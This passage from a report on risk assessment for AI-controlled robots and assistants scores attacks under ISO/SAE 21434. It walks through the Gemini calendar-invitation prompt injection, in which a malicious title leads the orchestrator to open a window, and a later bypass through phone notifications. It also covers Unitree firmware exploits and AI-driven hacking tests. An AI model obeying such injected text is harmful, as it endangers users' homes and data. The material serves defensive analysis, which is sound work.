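In the fourth phase, a safety check that relied on the same prediction would also approve the turn. The scheme is an analysis of how such attacks could unfold, based partly on results from other kinds of AI, so no single experiment has demonstrated all five phases on a robot.

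### Ordinary software flaws in the robot

An attacker who can take over the robot's own computer doesn't need to fool the model. The best evidence for this kind of attack concerns Unitree robots, which are common in laboratories. Some police departments already use them, according to *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026).

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an attack called UniPwn on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that UniPwn gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of the robot. The attack relied on two mistakes in the function that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi.

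The first was a cryptographic key built into the software, which the US government's vulnerability database lists as a hard-coded key. Because the affected robots used identical keys, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on others. The second was command injection, in which a program runs text from outside as if it were one of its own commands. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* attributes this flaw to firmware that the four models share. (Firmware is the software built into a device.)

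The researchers warned that an infected robot could look for others nearby and take them over without human help. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that actual spread would depend on how owners configure, update and run their robots. BeyondMachines lists four flaws with severity scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10. The flaws give an attacker control when combined, so the lower scores could mislead a team that rated each flaw alone.

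In a separate audit, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also warned that an AI program installed on the robot could attack the network around it. In a hospital, the robot would then be a way into systems unrelated to its deliveries. Piacente reports that the manufacturer answered the researchers at first and then stopped.

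In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, described a weakness in how Unitree protects its updates. The weakness appeared to affect every robot Unitree sold at the time. An attacker could alter an update so that the robot would trust it, but this was only one step of an attack because there was no publicly documented way of getting the altered update onto a robot.

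In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two complete attacks on the education version of the G1. One starts over Bluetooth and needs no pairing or password. The other starts from a nearby network and goes through the function for uploading knowledge to the robot's AI chat software. This AI feature gave the attacker a new route, but the flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, and the attack did not depend on misleading a model. Laflamme also said that one robot could infect the next, which he had tested on two robots in one room.

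His work took about three months (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). That would score 17 points for time on the automotive scale, but someone who follows the published account might need only a day, which scores zero. Publication also alerts owners, though, so repeating the attack should work only on robots that nobody has updated.

Three cases collected in Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) differ mainly in where the attacker starts and whether a repair exists.

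| Robot | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker gains | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | Bluetooth range | The computer that controls movement, cameras and speakers | Cloud service fixed in July 2026; firmware of 1 September reportedly blocks the attack |
| Shark robot vacuums | A digital certificate taken from another Shark vacuum | Remote control and, on some models, the camera, home map and Wi-Fi password | Fixed on the company's side by 20 July 2026 |
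| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces | The robot's internal Wi-Fi | Steering, cameras and the emergency stop | None reported in the official advisory |

The last column needs a date because the status of a fix can change within days. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* identified no confirmed fixed firmware for the G1. The new version came out four days later, and Laflamme has not checked whether the fix works.

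The Shark demonstration is easy to overstate. The researcher controlled one vacuum from another, and he owned both. He separately saw replies linked to the command feature for about 674,000 serial numbers, which shows only that those vacuums were connected. Nobody has shown that they were all open to attack, or that anyone attacked them.

A database that a hacking community launched in December 2026 lists 1,134 disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. An attacker can exploit 897 of these (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware. Just under half of the 255 weaknesses that concern robots specifically have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. By the group's own assessment, 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety. The number of hardware attacks may be low partly because researchers look for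 them less, since wireless flaws are cheaper to investigate and easier to report than attacks on chips.

An attacker who steals the keys can get past a robot's security features. In a 2025 study of ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, an attack through the software supply chain stole the keys and took over an autonomous platform even though its protected mode was on. The hospital would therefore also have to know who supplies the packages on its server.

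### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly on their own machines. But members of the public committed the hostile acts against robotaxis, and the passengers had not volunteered.

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo with three people inside, punched its windows and threatened to kill them. The car stayed still for about six minutes because it is designed not to move when someone is close. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away while someone stood beside it, and that the passengers couldn't take over the driving. In 2024 another man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car, which effectively disabled it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that people sprayed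 graffiti on Waymo cars and set them on fire during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

None of these people hacked anything. The San Francisco attacker stopped the car by standing in the road, and got the same result as the researchers who made a robot stop by abusing its safety behaviour. An analysis limited to software would miss this attack, even though it takes no skill, equipment or knowledge of the car. Removing the rule that stops the car for people would be worse than leaving it open to this attack. Anyone can also trap the hospital's delivery robot by standing in front of it, so the team should rate how serious a delay to its cargo would be.

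Malfunctions can also look like attacks. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that a fault stopped at least 100 robotaxis in Wuhan, China. A coordinated attack on a fleet might look much the same to a bystander. According to *From bits to atoms*, a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can likewise cause the same failure in a single sensor.

No criminal group or state is known to be responsible for any of the cases above, and Modern Robotics reports no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a company may keep an incident private or lack the logs to tell an attack from a fault.

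## What did the automotive method find when it was applied to a deployed AI assistant?

The hospital's team would learn most from *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), in which the researchers attacked a product people already use and then rated the attacks with a method like a TARA. They adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to assistants built on Google's Gemini. These assistants could read a user's email and calendar and operate the windows, boiler and lights in an apartment.

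### How an invitation opens a window

The party at risk is a private individual who uses Gemini on the web, on a phone or through Google Assistant. The assets are the user's data, the apps and devices the assistant controls, and what the researchers call the user's mode and mood, such as their current location and state of mind. The attacker might be a burglar who wants a window open or a spouse who wants to know where the user is. The attacker knows the user's email address but isn't an expert in attacking AI.

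The window attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks the assistant about the week's events. A calendar agent fetches the titles and passes them to the orchestrator, the language model that plans the work and calls the other agents.
3. The orchestrator treats the malicious title as an instruction to open the window once the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks".
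4. The user thanks the assistant, and the orchestrator tells the home agent to open the window.

Gemini already had two rules against this kind of attack. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working material private and shared only its output. The attack broke neither rule, because the calendar agent only returned text and the orchestrator started the home agent itself.

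Users can set their calendar to add invitations automatically only from senders they know. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default setting, and that a spouse or colleague would be a known sender anyway.

They sort the threats into five classes. Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation, while long-term memory poisoning also affects later ones. In tool misuse, the agent that read the malicious text uses its own tools to do harm, for example by deleting calendar events. Automatic agent invocation activates a different agent, as in the window attack, and automatic app invocation opens other apps on the phone.

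The researchers present 14 scenarios as demonstrated, all on their own user accounts. The evidence for three of these is indirect. They cite someone else's demonstration that disinformation can be planted in memory, and they infer phishing and a self-spreading worm from related attacks that did work. They give no success rates, so the study shows that the attacks can work but not how reliably.

### The two scales

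As in most uses of the standard, the impact of a threat is its worst rating in any of the four categories. The study uses five impact levels instead of four and defines them for a person at home.

| Impact | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under 100 dollars | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on mental health | Non-sensitive data leaks |
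| Moderate | Under 1,000 dollars | Some effort to reverse | Significant effect on mental health, or a trivial one on the home, such as lights going off | Attacker learns the user's town or neighbourhood |
| Severe | Under 10,000 dollars | Significant effort to reverse | A change to the home that could lead to worse, such as an open window | Important data leaks, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over 10,000 dollars | Loss of a capability, such as access to an account | Danger to life, such as a hijacked moving car | Emails, passwords or live video leak |

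Likelihood replaces attack feasibility. It uses the standard's five kinds of effort and adds user interaction (how much the victim has to do). Each factor is scored from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack, whereas more points in the standard mean a harder one.

| Score | Equipment | Expertise | Window of opportunity | Knowledge | Preparation time | User interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
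| 3 | Laptop or phone | Layman | Any time | Public | Under a day | None |
| 2 | A graphics processor, server or special radio | Computing graduate | Frequent | User's email address | Under a week | A common request |
| 1 | A cluster of graphics processors | Doctoral-level AI expert | About once a month | User's password | Under a month | An unusual request |
| 0 | Tools only threat actors own | Several experts | About once a year | The assistant's internal implementation | Under a year | Extensive help from the user |

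These definitions are more concrete than the standard's labels, which should help two analysts reach the same score. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers who found that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently, and "about once a month" leaves less room for disagreement.

The average of the six scores gives the likelihood. An average below 0.6 means very unlikely, 0.6 to just under 1.2 unlikely, 1.2 to just under 1.8 moderately likely, 1.8 to just under 2.4 likely, and 2.4 or more very likely. A matrix then gives the risk.

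| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

"Likelihood" is a misleading name for the average, which leaves out motive just as the standard's points do.

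### From the window to a risk level

For the window attack, the attacker needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), the user's email address (2) and less than a day to prepare (3). They can send an invitation at any time (3), and the user only has to ask a common question (2).

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = \frac{15}{6} = 2.5$$

That makes the attack very likely. The financial impact is negligible and the operational impact minor, because the user can close the window. The safety impact is severe, since a burglar could climb in. The privacy impact is critical, since someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact rating is the highest of the four, so both the impact and the risk are critical.

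The physical danger alone would have given a very high risk, and a possible photograph raised it to critical. This matters when comparing the window case with one in which a robot hits a patient.

All the other threats except phishing have the same likelihood score, so the differences in their risk come entirely from impact. Phishing requires the user to hand over their details, so its user-interaction score is 0 and its average is 2.17, or likely.

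| Class | Scenario | Risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
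| | Turning on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching the lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| | Spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the table has ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The published figure would fit 11 out of 15, so the researchers may have counted the video attack twice, since they demonstrated it both by invitation and by email. CODE BLUE's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the conference's summary of their talk, also counts 15 exploits. The researchers also list the risk of disinformation as low, although they describe its impact as minor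 and the attack as very likely, which should give a medium risk.

Neither slip matters much, and the main result is fairly robust. The window attack's total of 15 is the lowest that counts as "very likely", so losing one point would lower it to "likely". But even if every threat dropped to "likely", the same ten would still be rated high or above. The result depends much more on how the researchers set the impact levels. For example, turning on a boiler counts as a high risk because they rate its impact as moderate.

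The percentage is also weak evidence about physical harm, because only three of the 14 scenarios involve operating anything in the home. The other 11 concern data, messages and the user's phone.

### What averaging does to a difficult attack

An attack might require knowledge of the assistant's internal implementation, which outsiders don't have, but be trivial in every other respect. It would score 0 for knowledge and 3 for everything else, which averages 2.5. The calendar invitation, which anyone with the target's email address could send, also scores 2.5.

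Neither averaging the factors nor summing them, as the standard does, lets one missing requirement rule out an attack. An average of six factors is only their sum divided by six, and the standard's sum produces the same error in this case. The standard adds 11 points for strictly confidential knowledge but still rates the attack's feasibility as high.

The methods diverge when the difficulties add up, because the standard gives large and uneven points while the study weights every factor equally.

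| What the attack needs | Study's average | Standard's sum |
|---|---|---|
| The internal implementation | 2.5, very likely | 11, high |
| That and several experts | 2.0, likely | 19, medium |
| Both of those and most of a year | 1.5, moderately likely | 38, very low |

If the last attack had the worst possible impact, it would be a high risk in the study's matrix but a 2 out of 5 in the standard's example matrix. The ratings differ because, in the study, one factor can change the average by at most half a point. The bands are 0.6 wide, so no single factor can move an attack by more than one band. In the standard, elapsed time alone can add 19 points, enough to lower an attack's feasibility from high to very low.

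A vehicle example shows the same effect with less extreme numbers. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) compares two versions of an attack. The version that requires confidential design data, an expert and up to a month scores 21 points under the standard's method, which means low feasibility. The version that doesn't require the data scores 8 points, or high feasibility. Only 7 points of the 13-point difference come from the knowledge factor, and the other 6 come from the time and expertise that an attacker saves by not needing the data.

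If neither version needs the victim's help, the averages on the study's scale would be roughly 1.5 and 2.33, putting the two attacks one band apart instead of two. The average would then give an analyst a weaker signal of whether secrecy protects a system.

The rating of the calendar attacks still holds, because they are easy on nearly every factor. On the standard's scale, the window attack would total between 3 and 6 points, depending on whether an email address counts as restricted knowledge, and its feasibility would be high either way. The average becomes a problem when an attack is hard, as attacks are meant to be once a company has added defences.

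### The residual risk

Nassi and colleagues re-scored their threats on the assumption that the assistant has the following five protections.

| Protection | How it works |
|---|---|
| Context isolation | Agents share only their output, and only with the orchestrator |
| Input and output checks | Fixed rules look for offensive language or attempts to call another agent |
| Control flow integrity | The user confirms actions that involve outside data, or the assistant doesn't carry them out |
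| A/B testing | The system compares what would happen with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ |
| Chaining prevention | One request can't set off a series of tools or agents without confirmation |

They also recommend a countdown before an action and a button to reverse it afterwards, but leave these out of the re-scoring. A countdown relies on the user to notice the attack, and a reversal comes too late to prevent it.

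They reason that getting past the five protections would take an AI expert (1), a cluster of graphics processors (1), detailed knowledge of the protections (0) and several months (0). The window of opportunity stays at 3 and user interaction at 2. The scores total 7 and average 1.17, so every attack is now rated unlikely. Impact doesn't change, but the six worst threats fall to medium risk and the others to low or very low.

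This result depends on a judgement about how much effort a future attacker would need, since Nassi and colleagues didn't build the protections and attack them. They say Gemini already had one of the five protections, context isolation, when their attacks succeeded. They also give the same 7 points to every class of threat, although only chaining prevention defends against tool misuse and all five protections defend against automatic agent invocation.

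The re-scoring is also much more sensitive to small changes than the original scoring. One more point in any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and make the attacks moderately likely. The six threats now rated medium, including the open windows, would then rise to high.

Google described different defences. The researchers had reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and by late June Google said that it had deployed more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for malicious instructions. It said that it had re-run the original prompts, with many variations, in an internal testing programme, but its statement includes no results. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its product.

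These defences overlap with the five in the re-scoring, most clearly in asking the user to confirm. But the residual scores don't measure how safe Gemini was after Google's changes, because the researchers scored a different set of protections.

### What happened after the fixes

Or Yair, one of the study's three researchers, later tried the attacks again. SafeBreach, the security company that employs him, published the results in June 2026 as *Gemini's Secret Affair*. The earlier way of triggering a tool now failed every time, so Google's fix had stopped the original attack. Yair then got around the fix with messages that arrive as phone notifications instead of calendar invitations. Almost all the earlier scenarios worked again, including those involving the windows, boiler, lights and video stream.

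The new attack also planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory. SafeBreach says attempts to do this in the first study had failed. SafeBreach reported its findings on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement on the first study. Google confirmed on 14 November that its improved classifier stopped the new attacks too.

This is the closest thing to a test of the residual scores, although the protections were Google's rather than the five proposed. Yair worked out by trial and error how the new protection probably worked. He does not report using a cluster of graphics processors or inside knowledge. Those two requirements, along with the months of preparation, did most to make the re-scored attacks look hard.

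Suppose the new attack still needed an expert (1) and most of a year (0), which are assumptions that favour the defender. It would also need ordinary equipment (3), the victim's contact details (2), no special timing (3) and a common request (2). The scores total 11 and average 1.83, which would make the attack likely and the open window a very high risk instead of a medium one.

SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that another security company, Miggo, found a separate problem: ordinary-looking text in an invitation's description could get private meeting data out of Gemini. According to Android Authority, the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the first study, and Google has since blocked it.

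The pattern fits how Schneier and Google's security team describe the underlying weakness. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, argues that nobody can block these attacks as a class because language models can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. He describes a repeating cycle in which Google collects new attacks, generates variants and compares how often they succeed with a defence on and off. He says the success rate has fallen but gives no figures.

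A residual score for such an assistant should therefore come with a date and a list of the attacks tried, but the study gives its score of 1.17 without either.

Later work also suggests splitting the attack up before scoring it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides such attacks into seven steps, from getting the text into the model, through persistence in its memory and spread to other systems, to the final harmful action. This is closer to an attack path in a TARA than a single set of six scores for the whole attack would be, because a team can see which step a new defence makes harder. The paper acknowledges that the steps don't always have sharp boundaries.

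TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the notification attack in the real world.

### How far this carries to robots and cars

The study shows that text from a stranger could operate physical equipment through a product the public was using. This supports the hospital's concern about its parcel labels, but doesn't show how often a label would work on the delivery robot.

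A window is also easier to attack than a moving machine, because the attack takes one command instead of a series of movements that might be interrupted.

The impact scale would need changes before the hospital could use it. Its safety column goes from an open window to danger to life, with no obvious place for a broken wrist. Like AgentHeLLM, it mainly covers harm to the user, so it leaves out the patient in the corridor. The researchers point out that an attacker can send the same invitation to many people with almost no extra effort, but neither scale accounts for the number of victims.

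The hospital can still try the likelihood scale on its two attacks, but the scores for the maintenance port are approximate because the knowledge and expertise levels don't fit a motor controller well.

| Factor | Text on a parcel label | Tampering through the maintenance port |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Preparation time | 2 | 1 |
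| User interaction | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.33, likely | 1.67, moderately likely |
| Risk with critical impact | Very high | High |

The two attacks rank in the same order as under the standard, which gave the label attack a 5 and the port attack a 3. But the port attack gets almost a third of its points from user interaction, because the attacker needs no help from the nurse. Without that factor, the averages would be 2.4 and 1.4, and the attacks would be two bands apart instead of one. User interaction matters for an assistant that waits for questions, but it is much less useful to the hospital for assessing an attacker who opens up the robot with tools.

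Cars are closer to what the original study tested, since Gemini in the car can now draw on the driver's calendar and email. SafeBreach also expects people to have messages read aloud while driving, when they can't easily check the screen. But the researchers ran their experiments on phones and computers, not in a car. A carmaker can conclude from the experiments that calendar titles belong on its list of attack paths. What an attacker could do through that path depends on which functions the assistant controls in that car.

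## How should feasibility and impact be rated when an agent controls a machine?

The standard's feasibility scale and the version adapted to Gemini both measure the effort a person needs to devise and carry out an attack. Someone attacking a physical agent can now have an AI system do much of the skilled work, and can keep rewording instructions until the agent obeys. The hospital's team therefore has to reconsider each feasibility factor. It also has to rate harm that depends on who is near the robot and whether anyone can stop it.

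### Expertise and time

Attacks in plain language need little technical skill, as the spoken attack on Unitree's robot dog showed. They can also be quick, but Breier and Hou explain that the standard's time factor includes finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it as well as carrying out the attack, all judged against what experts know at the time of the rating. An AI system that finds weaknesses quickly can therefore lower the points for both time and expertise, even if the robot has not changed.

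In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested three consumer robots with CAI, a program in which a language model plans and runs security tests. CAI belongs to Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company that employs most of the researchers. They gave CAI only the name of each product. It looked for network and Bluetooth connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. A human operator guided the process and stepped in when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud servers.

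| Robot | Flaws found | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Take full control through an open debugging service, then use shared credentials to send commands to 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Connect by Bluetooth without a password and reach an interface that includes motor commands |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Move the robot, spray water or reset it by Bluetooth without a password |

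The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high severity. The evidence for the physical dangers varies. They demonstrated motor commands on the window cleaner, but describe switching off its suction while it hangs on a window only as something an attacker could do. They had no working attack for two of the exoskeleton's flaws and didn't confirm a suspected error that might reverse a motor setting.

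The study's own comparison gives about seven hours for CAI against an estimated 33 for experts, a much smaller gap than its claim that finding these flaws would previously have taken months. The times aren't controlled measurements, and a separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The study didn't compare novices with experts, so it shows that AI can speed up the search but not that a layperson could run it alone.

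Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the result, because it makes both CAI and a defence product for robots, and the paper argues that such defences now need generative AI. One co-author works for IOActive, which sells security assessments of robots. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) says that specialist expertise is no longer a barrier. But the company also reports finding the same kinds of flaws in robots in 2017, such as missing passwords and unsigned software updates. These flaws take little skill to find, with or without AI, so the robots were an easy test.

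The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run a harder test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, where the task was to obtain an administrator's credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168.

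These figures need qualifying because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and one of the standard Windows protections was off. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer ones.

An earlier AISI test is closer to an attack on a robot or vehicle. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

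Suppose the team had rated an attack on the robot's server from elsewhere in the hospital's network, assuming an expert (6) who needed up to six months (17) and had a moderate window of opportunity (4). The total of 27 means very low feasibility and, with severe impact, a risk value of 2, so the hospital retained the risk. Now suppose an AI system does the work in a day (0) for someone proficient (3). The window stays at 4, and a model without safeguards counts as specialised equipment (4). The total falls to 11, which raises feasibility to high and the risk value to 5.

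Zero Energy alone isn't a reason for the hospital to adopt the new total, because it was a different network and nobody was watching it. The hospital should still check the old total before keeping it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated and to revisit risks they have already accepted. The NCSC also expects models that anyone can download to reach this capability during 2027. The attacker would then no longer need special access to a model, and the total would fall to 7.

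Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. This is a reason to rate the hospital's network on its own defences and to record when the rating was made.

### Knowledge, opportunity and equipment

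An attacker may not need inside knowledge of the hospital's planning model, because they can rent the same model. The rented model serves the same purpose as the spare unit in Breier and Hou's hardware example.

Attacks may also transfer from one model to another, as the adversarial patches in UPA-RFAS were meant to do. An attack on the delivery robot might not transfer, because wording that worked in rehearsal could fail with the hospital's own prompt. Under Breier and Hou's evidence rule, the team would rate the knowledge an attack requires as public (0 points) until tests showed that attackers needed to know the hospital's prompt. That result might justify 3 points for restricted knowledge.

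Opportunity changes more, because outsiders have little chance to carry out most hardware attacks but a much better chance of attacking an agent that reads its surroundings. The delivery robot currently reads only parcel labels. If the hospital also let it read door signs, any visitor could attempt an attack by holding up a sheet of paper with instructions written on it.

This barely changes the points. The window of opportunity would go from easy (1) to unlimited (0), and the label attack's total from 5 to 4, although the possible attackers would include everyone who walks through the building. The scale measures how hard it is for one attacker to get access, not how many people already have it. Breier and Hou also cite research by Kamtam and colleagues, who found that the factor doesn't separate remote attacks from physical ones. The team could record who can put text in front of the camera,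 which would at least show when that group grows.

The equipment rating needs a similar note. A printer and a rented language model that suggests wordings for the label both count as standard equipment. But a tool can become easier to get after the assessment, and the NCSC expects this to happen with AI models capable of hacking.

### Attacks that work by chance

The five factors don't account for chance. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a label that fails on one attempt may work on a later one. Whether an attacker can succeed therefore has no yes-or-no answer, and the team needs to know how often an attempt succeeds and how many attempts the attacker gets.

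Let $p$ be the probability that one try succeeds. The try fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times, or $(1-p)^n$. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a malicious label works 5% of the time and an attacker makes 60 independent attempts, the probability that all of them fail is $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046. The attacker therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise that its robot resists 95% of malicious labels.

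| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 60 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

The same arithmetic limits what the hospital can learn from a test in which no attack succeeds. Suppose it tries 60 malicious labels and none works. A robot that obeys 5% of such labels would still pass this test about one time in twenty, so the result is good evidence that the rate is below roughly 5%, but it can't show that the rate is zero. To get the same assurance for a rate of 1%, the hospital would need to try about 300 labels and have none succeed.

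All of this assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which may be false for several reasons. If the model gives the same answer to the same label every time, printing 60 copies is no better than printing one. Suppose 5% of wordings always work and the rest never do. With 60 copies of one randomly chosen wording, the chance that at least one label works is 5%. With 60 wordings chosen separately, it is 95%. The average success rate per label is the same in both tests, so the hospital has to record whether it varied the wording or repeated it.

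An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. Defenders can lower the chance of success. A pharmacist who finds a strange label on the third parcel may start checking all of them, and the provider may replace the model partway through the attempts.

The number of tries also affects the points for time. Suppose the label works 5% of the time, and the attacker can sneak one parcel a day into the tray. Sixty tries take about two months, which falls in the "up to six months" category. If the attacker can test labels on a rented copy of the model, those tries might take an afternoon, and the pharmacy would see only the label that worked.

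| How the attacker finds a wording | Time | Other factors | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel a day in the hospital | 17 | 4 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Rehearsal on a copy of the model | 0 | 4 | 4 | High | 5 |

The second row assumes that the wording also works in the hospital. If it works there only some of the time, the attacker may need a few real parcels, but not 60. The team should use the lower total unless it has evidence that rehearsal doesn't help.

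If half of the bad plans are never carried out, a 5% rate of bad plans becomes a 2.5% rate of bad movements, and the chance of at least one bad movement in 60 independent tries is about 78%. A single bad movement may be enough to harm a patient who uses a walking frame.

### How much harm the machine can do

Speed matters a great deal in a collision because a robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. If the delivery robot weighs 80 kg, it carries 90 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 10 at 0.5. But energy alone doesn't determine injury. A light push can break a frail patient's hip, and a robot that pins someone against a wall can keep pressing after it has stopped moving. The team should therefore rate impact for the people likely to be in the corridor.

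The people at risk may have nothing to do with the robot. Someone who hijacked the window-cleaning robot could endanger a passer-by, whereas the exoskeleton mainly endangers its wearer.

Harm also differs in whether anyone can undo it. Staff can send back a misdirected parcel, but they can't reverse a dose of medicine that a patient has already swallowed. The standard's impact categories have no separate rating for reversibility. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023) reports that one risk assessment method, PIER, adds a metric for recovery. That metric covers how well critical parts of the vehicle recover, so it would help in rating a stranded robot but not a patient's broken hip.

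A single flaw can also expose many machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues started with one robot lawnmower and extracted credentials that the whole fleet shared. The manufacturer's message server still had its default administrator password. They could then list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them, though they don't report driving anyone else's.

The standard's impact scale doesn't count victims, so 267 severe injuries would score no higher than a single one. The hospital could add a damage scenario in which all its robots misbehave at once, and record how many machines the attack reaches. Twenty robots misbehaving together would be worse than twenty separate incidents, because the staff who could have dealt with one robot would be busy with the others.

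### TARA 2.0

Whether a person can step in matters most for self-driving vehicles. The car industry's automation levels run from 0 to 5. A level 4 vehicle does all the driving under set conditions, such as on certain routes, while a level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) argue in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing methods neglect these differences, and propose a version of TARA for levels 4 and 5.

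Its main change for feasibility is a sixth factor, the automation level:

$$F = t + e + k + o + q + l$$

The first five terms are the usual time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, and $l$ is the automation level. Each scores from 0 to 3, and a lower total means an easier attack. Automation level is included because an operator, on board or remote, may guide a level 4 vehicle to a safe stop if someone attacks its sensors, while a level 5 vehicle has no operator to do this. In the worked example, an attacker feeds forged satellite positions into the vehicle's internal network. The same attack has medium feasibility at level 4 and high feasibility at level 5.

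TARA 2.0 also gives more weight to privacy. It adds privacy threats to the six STRIDE types, which makes eleven classes, and it rates impact for each attack path instead of each damage scenario. The impact is a weighted sum:

$$I = w_s i_s + w_f i_f + w_o i_o + w_p i_p$$

Here $i$ is the score for damage to each of safety, finances, operation and privacy, and is 0, 1, 10 or 100, from negligible to severe. For privacy, both the score and the weight depend on how sensitive the data is, how easily someone can link it to a person and what protections exist. Experts choose the other weights $w$, between 0 and 10. Benyahya and colleagues compare this with a formula that fixes the weights at 10 for safety and finances and 1 for operation and privacy. They attribute that formula to the ISO/SAE standard, but the standard lets each company decide how to combine the ratings. In their example, an attack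 that links travel data to a passenger has negligible impact under the fixed weights but moderate impact under TARA 2.0.

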